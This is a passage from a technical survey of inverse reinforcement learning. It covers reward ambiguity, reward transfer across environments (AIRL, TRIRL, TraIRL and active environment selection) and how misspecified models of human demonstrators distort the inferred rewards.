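Skalse and Abate's analysis of reward ambiguity implies that data from a single environment can't guarantee transfer without further assumptions. One source of ambiguity is S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but preserves an action's average reward only under the original transition probabilities. For example, when an action leads to L or R with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 6 and −4, because both average 1. If the chance of reaching L changes, the first average stays at 1, but the second rises to 5 when the chance is 90% and falls to −3 when it is 10%. More extreme rewards can make this gap arbitrarily large, and no amount of data from the original environment would reveal it.

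Observers can rule out one source of ambiguity by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. But potential shaping can then cause errors when the environment changes, because the shaping terms no longer cancel if an action leads to a different state than before.

The other remedy is to watch the demonstrator in a second environment. Rolland and colleagues' rank test shows when two environments are enough, but it assumes the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. They show that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any transition probabilities if the experts' environments differ enough. They also give a condition under which one expert is sufficient for small changes to the environment, and an algorithm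 with a PAC guarantee for learning transferable rewards from demonstrations.

With limited data, the error in the recovered reward depends on how much the environments differ, which a yes-or-no rank test doesn't measure. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour in measuring this difference by angles. In the simplest case, each environment narrows the reward down to a line, and the true reward is where the two lines cross. If sampling error shifts one line by a distance $\epsilon$, the crossing point moves by $\epsilon/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the lines. The crossing point moves by only $\epsilon$ if the lines are at right angles, but by about $57\epsilon$ if the angle is one degree, even though that pair of environments also passes the rank test.

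Sometimes the observer has no second environment and must choose among the compatible rewards. Villin and colleagues cite work by Lazzati and Metelli that looks for rewards robust to the remaining ambiguity. Their 2025 paper uses the average of compatible rewards, called a reward centroid. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the best policy for the centroid also has the highest average return across the compatible rewards. Suppose a driver choosing among roads A, B and C always takes A. Averaging every set of values between 0 and 1 that makes A the best gives 0.75 for A and 0.375 for each of the others. If A closes, the centroid gives B and C equal value, which is reasonable because the driver's trips contain no information about which is better. An arbitrary compatible reward might be much higher for one than the other.

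### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is the best-known attempt to learn a transferable reward from a single environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built it around a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from an imitator. The discriminator has a particular form:

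$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the imitator's policy, which the algorithm already knows, so only the function $f$ has to be learned. Training repeats four steps:

1. Let the imitator act and record what it does.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ separates the expert's steps from the imitator's.
3. Compute the imitator's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
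4. Improve the imitator on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The average of $-\log\pi$ over the imitator's own actions is its entropy, so the imitator maximises $f$ plus entropy. This is the maximum causal entropy objective, with $f$ as the reward function.

When the imitation is perfect, $D$ is ½ everywhere, as in GAIL, so $\exp f$ must equal the expert's policy and $f = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Cao and colleagues' formula gives this same reward when every state value is zero. The reward only restates the policy, so it favours the expert's usual action in each state, regardless of what that action leads to in the new environment. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the environment. A disentangled reward leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities considered.

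To disentangle the reward, they split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping, and $g$ is the reward the user keeps. In a deterministic environment where the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, the logarithm of the expert's policy is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the soft value of a state. Matching the two expressions suggests that $g$ equals $r$ and $h$ equals $V$. Fu and colleagues prove that this holds, up to constants, if the environment meets their decomposability condition.

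The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links also chain together, so if one state is linked to a second and the second to a third, the first is linked to the third.

The four-state world fails this condition. A leads to both L and R, which links them, but nothing links them to A or E. Suppose the true reward is 1 for being in L and 0 elsewhere. Another state-only reward, with 6 for L and 5 for R, explains the same behaviour because every path passes through exactly one of those states. If the exit from R closes, an agent using the second reward receives 5 at every step in R, so going right is worth 45 and going left 5.4. The agent therefore goes right, which is the wrong choice under the true reward, even though both rewards depend only on the state.

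If the agent could wait in any state, the condition would hold, and demonstrations that included visits to R could be used to tell the two rewards apart. In R, a demonstrator with the second reward would almost always wait to collect 5 at every step, while one with the true reward would get nothing for waiting. Fu and colleagues give this kind of waiting action as one way to satisfy the condition in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. They also state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition.

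"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves a converse, that when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that is disentangled under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. This justifies restricting the learned reward to a function of the state, $g(s)$, but only for demonstrators whose own reward ignores actions. If a demonstrator dislikes effort, $g(s)$ can't express their reward because effort depends on the actions they take.

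### AIRL's own transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 elsewhere, and the agent always started in state 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped version of it when the learned reward could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed as well as the one from the true reward, while the policy from the state-action reward barely beat choosing actions at random. Both rewards were learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so the difference came from restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state, as the true reward did.

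The continuous tasks were more demanding. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training a wall forces it to go round on the left, and in the test it has to go right instead. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action versions learned to reward the old path, which the new wall blocks.

In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant learns to run, and the experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs. When retrained with the state-only reward, the robot adopted a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. Its average return over five runs was 130. A policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59 and failed to move forward, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour in their experiments as "optimal or near-optimal",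 but on this task it earned only about 41% of the return achieved with the true reward.

Making the reward depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On the intact Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, state-only AIRL had a return of 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version.

### Later tests of AIRL

Ant with disabled legs became a standard benchmark, but published comparisons do not always use the same statistic. Ni and colleagues reported a return of 232.5 for f-IRL and listed 130.3 for AIRL. The f-IRL figure comes from their best run, while the AIRL figure is identical to the average that Fu and colleagues had published.

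Results also depend on the algorithm that trains the new agent. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses PPO when learning the reward with AIRL and soft actor-critic when training on that reward. The experiments add two more complicated mazes to the original one and include a cloned policy as a baseline. The upper reference point is an agent trained on the true reward, also with soft actor-critic. Without this control, a weak training algorithm can look like a bad reward.

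*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial methods have a more basic problem. Their discriminator compares the expert with the current imitator, so its output indicates only how to improve that imitator. It may not help a new agent that starts from scratch and behaves quite differently. Classical IRL avoids this by fully retraining the policy after every change to the reward, which takes too long in large tasks.

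Diwan and colleagues' method, TRIRL, keeps the policy optimal for the learned reward without full retraining. In each round, it trains a classifier to estimate the ratio of how often the expert visits each state and action to how often the current policy does. It moves the reward a step of size $\epsilon$ towards a constant multiple of the logarithm of that ratio, then improves the policy within a "trust region" of policies close to the previous one. If the trust region limits the improvement, the resulting policy is not optimal for the new reward. Diwan and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the reward given by a smaller step, $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly the trust region constrained the policy. The algorithm uses this smaller step instead, so in theory every round ends with a policy that is optimal for its reward.

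The table compares the two methods in the original environment, after training a new agent there from scratch, and after training a new agent in a changed environment. A score of 1 equals the expert's performance.

| Changed environment | AIRL: original | AIRL: retrained | AIRL: transferred | TRIRL: original | TRIRL: retrained | TRIRL: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped maze | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
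| Ant, front legs disabled | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Half-Cheetah, headwind | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Half-Cheetah, Mars gravity | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The maze scores, 0.96 for TRIRL and 0.06 for AIRL, overstate the difference in how well the two rewards transfer. AIRL scored only 0.45 in the training maze, so it had not learned the task properly even there. Its transfer score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64, and Diwan and colleagues note that only a fraction of the runs reached any meaningful performance. The version of TRIRL in these tests also had the advantage of a reward built as a weighted sum of features. Diwan and colleagues say this can greatly improve the learned reward, and they describe AIRL as unable to use it.

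AIRL often failed even in the original environment. On the intact Ant, its score fell from 0.59 to 0.10 when a policy was retrained from scratch on the learned reward. Both methods did better on the disabled Ant than on the intact one, perhaps because each score is relative to an expert for the same robot, and the disabled Ant's expert performs worse. We need the retraining score in the original environment to tell how much of a low transfer score is due to the new environment, but many studies don't report it.

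TRIRL also does worse under harder environment changes, reaching only 0.30 under Mars gravity. Diwan and colleagues say their method doesn't remove the ambiguity in IRL.

### Learning from more than one environment

Even when the dynamics stay the same, an agent may start somewhere the demonstrator never went. *BC-IRL* illustrates this with a point that must reach the centre of a square, using four demonstrated paths. A maximum entropy method learned a reward that was high only close to those paths, so it gave almost no guidance to an agent that started elsewhere. BC-IRL instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it reproduces the expert's actions. In difficult generalisation tests, including two robot control tasks, it succeeded more than twice as often as the baselines.

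Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, learn one reward from two environments at once. Their method, TraIRL, trains one network to compress states from both environments into a few numbers, and defines the reward on those numbers. In the Ant task, for instance, the legs move differently depending on which ones work, but the forward speed of the body matters in every version. When Gui and Doshi varied each measurement in turn, forward speed affected the compressed state most.

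In one experiment, a reward was learned from 50 demonstrations by a Half-Cheetah with a disabled rear leg and 50 by one with a disabled front leg. An agent with two working legs, trained on that reward, had a return of 5,835, or 91% of the expert's 6,420. The next-best method reached 4,513. Rewards learned from only one of the two disabled robots transferred much worse, with returns of about 3,160 and 3,350 on the intact robot. They hardly transferred between the two disabled robots. Training on the reward from the robot with a disabled rear leg gave a return of 4,867 on that robot and 533 on the other.

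TraIRL's success also depended on how strongly it penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output, a setting that could not be chosen using the training environments.

| Penalty weight | Return, rear leg disabled | Return, front leg disabled | Return, intact robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
| 5 | 4,499 | 4,314 | 3,989 |
| 10 (main results) | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| 100 | 173 | 156 | 150 |

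Someone who chose the weight that worked best on the two disabled robots would pick 1, and their agent would reach half the expert's level on the intact robot. They could find out that 10 is better only by scoring the new agent with the true reward, which nobody has in a real application.

In a harder test, Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a robot arm feeding a person and used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. TraIRL came closest to the expert, but the agents also received a bonus for reaching the goal, so the learned reward didn't have to specify the new task.

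In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) trained methods on several pairings of a robot's dynamics with a goal, then tested them on new pairings of dynamics and goals that had each appeared in training. The TraIRL method reached 96% to 98% of the expert's return when only the dynamics changed, but 50% to 57% on new pairings. The ConTraIRL method, which learns separate representations of dynamics and goals, reached 93% to 97%.

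The learner also had a sample of the expert's states in the target environment, 20% of one trajectory, so this is not transfer from the training environments alone. On Half-Cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 with half as many of these states, and to 0.04 with none. Every other method also scored close to zero without them. The environment also labelled each state with the stage of the task it belonged to, such as standing, walking or running.

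### Choosing environments that reveal more

If learning from two environments is better than learning from one, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Villin and colleagues consider a learner that can choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. This suits situations where the environment is easy to change but expert demonstrations are hard to get. For example, a robotics lab can easily alter an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

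Their method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in each part of the reward. It chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. As these estimates are unreliable at first, the learner begins by cycling through all the environments. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in any environment $P$, whether or not the learner had access to it, is then

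$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{N}\right) + O\left(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\right)$$

The loss is measured in reward plus entropy, and $N$ is the total number of demonstrations. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that allows for noise. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. In the second term, $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour in $P$ depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and $B$ is the limit on the size of the weights. The second term is zero if $P$ is one of the available environments.

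The experiments used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and Villin and colleagues recorded its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The ten available environments were about equally different from each other in one version, while in the other some were nearly alike and others were very different.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, equally different | Worst loss × 100, unequally different |
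|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, choosing after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRL, environment design by Buening and colleagues (2024) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

When IRL learned from a single environment, it did worse in new environments than behaviour cloning, which goes against the usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy. A likely explanation is that an agent optimises the whole learned reward in each new environment, including the part that the demonstrations left undetermined, and this can lead it into situations where the reward is wrong. A cloned policy makes mistakes too, but not for this reason. A wrong behavioural model can't explain the result, because these demonstrators fitted the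 assumed model exactly and the learner knew how random they were.

The warm-up was unnecessary in these tests, although the proof relies on it. In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with the same three goals. Without a warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100.

The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another. An ordinary demonstration, in which the expert heads straight for a goal, gives much less information about the squares along the way.

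## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as assumed?

The experts in Villin and colleagues' mazes chose their actions with exactly the kind of randomness that the learner expected, but people don't behave this way. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research finding that people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a short delay matters much more today than the same delay a year from now, and that many people are sensitive to risk. The standard behavioural models assume that people are risk-neutral and discount the future exponentially, at a constant rate. Researchers can build better models, but Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to expect one without errors. Whether IRL can learn what people want therefore depends on how much a small error in the model distorts the learned reward.

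More data won't correct a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator behaves. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a learner with the wrong behavioural model still converges to a specific reward, but that reward may not be the demonstrator's.

### Small deviations and opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes the function $f$, while the demonstrator really follows $g$. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

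$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call $f$ "$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$" if $R_h$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. They measure this with the STARC distance, which compares how the two rewards rank policies. The definition also requires that the error stay within $\epsilon$ when $f$ is correct, that $f$ can explain every policy $g$ produces, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

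Skalse and Abate prove that, for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, this holds exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Villin and colleagues make a similar assumption when they extend their analysis to a person who is slightly mistaken about a task's goal.

Skalse and Abate prove that a demonstrator's policy can be close to the model's prediction even when the inferred reward is far from the true one. This holds for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. For any distance between policies, however small, there are two rewards whose predicted policies are within that distance of each other but which rank policies in almost opposite orders.

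The simplest case is a driver who is nearly indifferent between two routes. If route A is worth 50.01, route B is worth 50 and $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes route A on 50.25% of trips. If the values were swapped, that share would be 49.75%. A habit that shifts half a percentage point of trips from A to B would therefore reverse the inferred ranking. Ruling out rewards close to zero doesn't help, because both rewards here are large and only their difference is small. Choosing the wrong route loses the driver only 0.01 in reward per trip, but STARC counts the reversed ranking as a complete failure because it measures losses relative to the largest difference the driver's choices could make.

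The same problem leads to larger losses when the demonstrator is confident. Suppose a driver values three roads at 20, 10 and 0, again with $\beta = 1$. The model predicts that the driver takes the middle road about once in 22,000 trips and the worst road about once in 485 million. If the driver misreads a sign and takes the worst road once in 10,000 trips, the learner will infer that the worst road is better than the middle one. If the best road then closes, an agent acting on the learned reward will take the worst road and lose 10 on every trip compared with the middle one.

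Optimal behaviour rarely determines how a reward ranks policies, so a model that assumes the demonstrator is optimal can infer a reward with large error even when that assumption is exactly right. For a small enough error tolerance $\epsilon$, the optimality model is therefore not robust to any misspecification.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

A learner must also assume a discount factor, and published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed factor differs at all from the real one, none of the three standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward. A reward that rates every policy the same is also at a distance of 0.5. The result holds in any environment where actions affect outcomes.

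In the four-state world, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner could then infer an additional reward of −178 for entering R and 200 for leaving it. At 0.89 these cancel, since 0.89 × 200 = 178, so the inferred reward predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly. At 0.9 they add up to 2, which is more than the 1 earned by going left, so going right looks better.

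This requires huge rewards that almost cancel. If the learner allowed no extra reward above 10 for leaving R, the same mismatch would change the value of going right by at most 0.1, and left would still be best. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their result, but the learner then has to know that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

An incorrect discount factor also undermines Cao and colleagues' remedy for ambiguity, which relies on two known discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines several experts who plan over different horizons, such as doctors who differ in how aggressively they wean patients. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, maximum causal entropy IRL may find no reward that reproduces the experts' policies, which reveals that an assumption is wrong. Otherwise, exactly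 one reward reproduces them, up to a constant. That reward may be false, but because it fits perfectly, the learner sees no sign of the error.

Errors about where actions lead have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate use a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to step right moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for either diagonal move. Both functions reverse these signs for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under either function, so both produce the same behaviour. On a firm floor, an agent that tries to step right always moves directly right, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. A learner that observes the demonstrator on the slippery floor but assumes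 the floor is firm may therefore infer a reward that, on a firm floor, is the opposite of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5.

A wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is much less harmful, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues measure loss in reward plus entropy, so a wrong scale still causes some loss. They show that the upper bound on this loss grows with the square of the relative error.

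### When better models do give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin by proving a pessimistic theorem but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the behavioural model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model.

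Their Theorem 2 shows that a demonstrator's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still lead to a squared error in the inferred reward parameters of more than half the largest possible. This holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any recorded dataset. The proof starts with the recorded actions, for example a steering angle of 12.4 degrees. It takes a true reward far from the one the learner will infer, and constructs a demonstrator with that reward who is unusually likely to choose angles extremely close to 12.4 degrees. This range is so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes, but the recorded action is now at its peak. The assumed model doesn't include this peak, so the learner explains the action with a different reward.

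Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because it tailors the demonstrator to data already recorded. New actions from the same demonstrator would rarely fall in the narrow range and would mostly match the model's predictions.

Theorem 3 bounds the expected error under an extra condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right]$$

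Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters, and $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the assumed and true policies. The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. The condition is that both policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters, meaning the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least $c$.

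With unlimited data, the argument takes two steps:

1. The inferred parameters fit the data best under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, moving from them to the true parameters lowers the average log-probability of the data by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance.
2. No model can give the data a higher average log-probability than the demonstrator's real policy does. The drop can therefore be no larger than the KL divergence between the real policy and the model at the true parameters.

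Combining these gives the bound. For example, suppose the two-route driver values A over B by 1, but a habit of taking B has the same effect as adding 0.34 to B's value. The driver then takes route A on 66% of trips instead of 73%, and the KL divergence is about 0.012. A learner who doesn't know about the habit infers a difference of 0.66, a squared error of 0.12. If the true difference must lie between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.16 and the bound is 0.15, only slightly above the actual error. If it can lie between −7 and 7, $c$ falls to about 0.0006 and the bound rises to 38, which is too large to be useful.

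Hong and colleagues informally describe log-concavity as a rule that once an action becomes less attractive as the parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they found a simple counterexample in a 3 by 3 grid with one unknown reward parameter. Going up from the centre is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so observing the agent go up doesn't show whether the parameter is low or high.

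### How the two theories fit together

Hong and colleagues also apply their bound to particular biases. If the learner and the demonstrator use different discount factors, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the difference between them. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who prove that an arbitrarily small difference can cause a large error. The two papers differ in three ways:

- **Ambiguity.** Hong and colleagues assume that the true parameters are the unique best fit to the recorded data under the correct model. This rules out rewards such as the −178 and 200 in the four-state world, and it also removes sampling error. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards fit equally well in most real tasks.
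- **Worst case or average.** Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, so a single bad pair is enough to break it. Hong and colleagues bound the expected error for policies that meet the curvature condition.
- **Distance.** Mistaking a difference of 0.01 for −0.01 is a squared error of 0.0004 for Hong and colleagues, and the largest possible error under STARC.

The two theories lead to the same conclusion about the confident driver on three roads. The value of the worst road barely affects that driver's behaviour, so $c$ is close to zero and Hong and colleagues' bound guarantees very little.

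Even where the bound applies, it can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it limits the KL divergence to 3.6, about 300 times the divergence caused by the driver's habit. Under these assumptions, it does guarantee that the worst possible error shrinks proportionally as the model improves. Skalse and Abate show that no such guarantee exists without restrictions on the reward.

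Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and describe how to make it probabilistic. Robustness within a set of rewards is enough if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the learner also picks from it. The set could be rewards of low complexity, for example, but nobody has shown which set contains human preferences.

### Biased demonstrators and ten lunar pilots

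Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases cause the kind of error that their pessimistic theorem allows. They began with three small gridworlds, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, by comparing 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

In a set of gridworld experiments, the learner assumed that every demonstrator was noisily optimal. Some demonstrators instead underestimated how often they would slip, so they took a dangerous route to the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others cared too little about the future and settled for the waypoint. In every gridworld, a small divergence between the model and the demonstrator led to a small error in the learner's estimate of the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.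 The experiments used exact probabilities instead of sampled demonstrations, so the only source of error was the wrong model.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others were still learning the game.

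Hong and colleagues collected landings from 10 people and trained one behaviour clone on all of their data to serve as the demonstrator. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off centre. Hong and colleagues gave the learner behavioural models that mixed near-optimal play with the clone in different proportions. The larger the clone's share, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position, and small errors in the model did not make its estimate very wrong.

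This is encouraging, but the test is much easier than learning what people value. The learner had to find only one number, so it could not confuse competing weights or recover a reward altered by shaping. The demonstrations also came from the clone rather than directly from people. Because the clone was trained on ten people's pooled landings, it blurs the differences between them and reproduces only the patterns it learned. The clone was also used to build the learner's models, so a perfect model was available by design and each improvement moved straight towards it. Someone who improves a model of real people may fix one bias while leaving another in place.

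### When a wrong model is worse than no inference

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports much larger errors. The experiment used 20 random tasks, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. Because the tasks were small, the researchers could apply Bayes' rule exactly, so none of the error came from an imperfect search.

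They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, changing one part of the recursion for optimal values at a time. These included Boltzmann rationality, optimism (inflating the probability of good outcomes), a short planning horizon, hyperbolic discounting, and valuing an experience by its best moment instead of its total. They scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to the true reward. A learner that ignores the demonstrations and assigns all 64 candidates equal probability has a log loss of $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$.

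When the learner treated a systematically biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, inference could be worse than this, because a wrong model can make the learner confident in the wrong reward. If the learner assigns the true reward a probability of 0.1%, the log loss is 6.9.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the error in an icy gridworld with a small reward near the bottom and a larger one further away at the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the small reward and walks towards it. A learner that assumes the person considered both rewards infers that the larger one can't be worth much more than the smaller one.

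An imperfect model of the demonstrator's bias could still be useful. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner could still do better even if it modeled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, substituting a low discount factor for a fixed planning horizon or vice versa.

### Biases that reveal preferences

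When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias exactly, seven of the eight types of bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which shrinks large gains and losses and weights losses differently from gains. With 30-step demonstrations, a strongly optimistic demonstrator was the most informative.

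Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between them whether speed matters a little or a lot, so an observer learns almost nothing about how much the driver values speed. A short-sighted driver who cares little about speed also merges between them, but one who cares a lot tries to pass the front car and goes off the road. An observer can therefore learn about the reward from the short-sighted driver's choice of manoeuvre.

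The table shows the results for three planning horizons, measured in steps. The driver had one of four possible weights on speed, so a perfect inference would gain $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A separate method estimated all the reward weights. The third column gives the cosine similarity between its estimates and the true weights, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. In the last column, 1 is the best possible return and 0 is the return for driving straight at constant speed.

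| Planning horizon | Information gained about the speed weight | Similarity of estimated weights | Return from acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The information gain at horizon 3 is about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question provides, because the driver either merges or tries to pass. The similarity figures are less impressive than they look because Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. The search drifted away from those weights at horizon 7, where behaviour contained little information, but the similarity of 0.999 at horizon 3 doesn't show that the method could have found them from another starting point.

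In all these comparisons, the learner had the correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can choose a real person's biases or observe their true reward directly. They expect it to be easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational, and they suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

### Options that the person never considered

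A learner can correctly model how someone chooses between options and still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

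Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that can be wrong about which routes a person could have taken, using four gridworlds with lava and a goal. They randomly chose which routes the person could demonstrate and which routes the robot believed were available. The person took the best available route, and the robot inferred the reward from it. Regret is the return lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

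| Routes the robot believed were available | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some real ones and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad routes and chose the least bad. The robot didn't know about the worse routes and assumed the person had turned down several better ones. Among the routes the robot considered, the person's was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes and lava.

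The first two rows differ only in which set of options belongs to the person and which to the robot. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. Their results suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few. If the robot's set contains every option the person had, the person's choice can't look like the worst available unless it was their only option.

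A more realistic bias also caused serious errors. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person in a gridworld who considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests the end of a task. A route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal would have been better. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

### Learning when nobody is optimal

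A learner can assume a limit on how much reward a demonstrator's mistakes lose, instead of modelling how people make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of feasible rewards. In the four-state world, an optimal demonstrator who always goes left for a reward of 1 shows only that going right is worth no more than 1. If a second demonstrator always goes right and loses at most 2, going right must be worth between −1 and 1.

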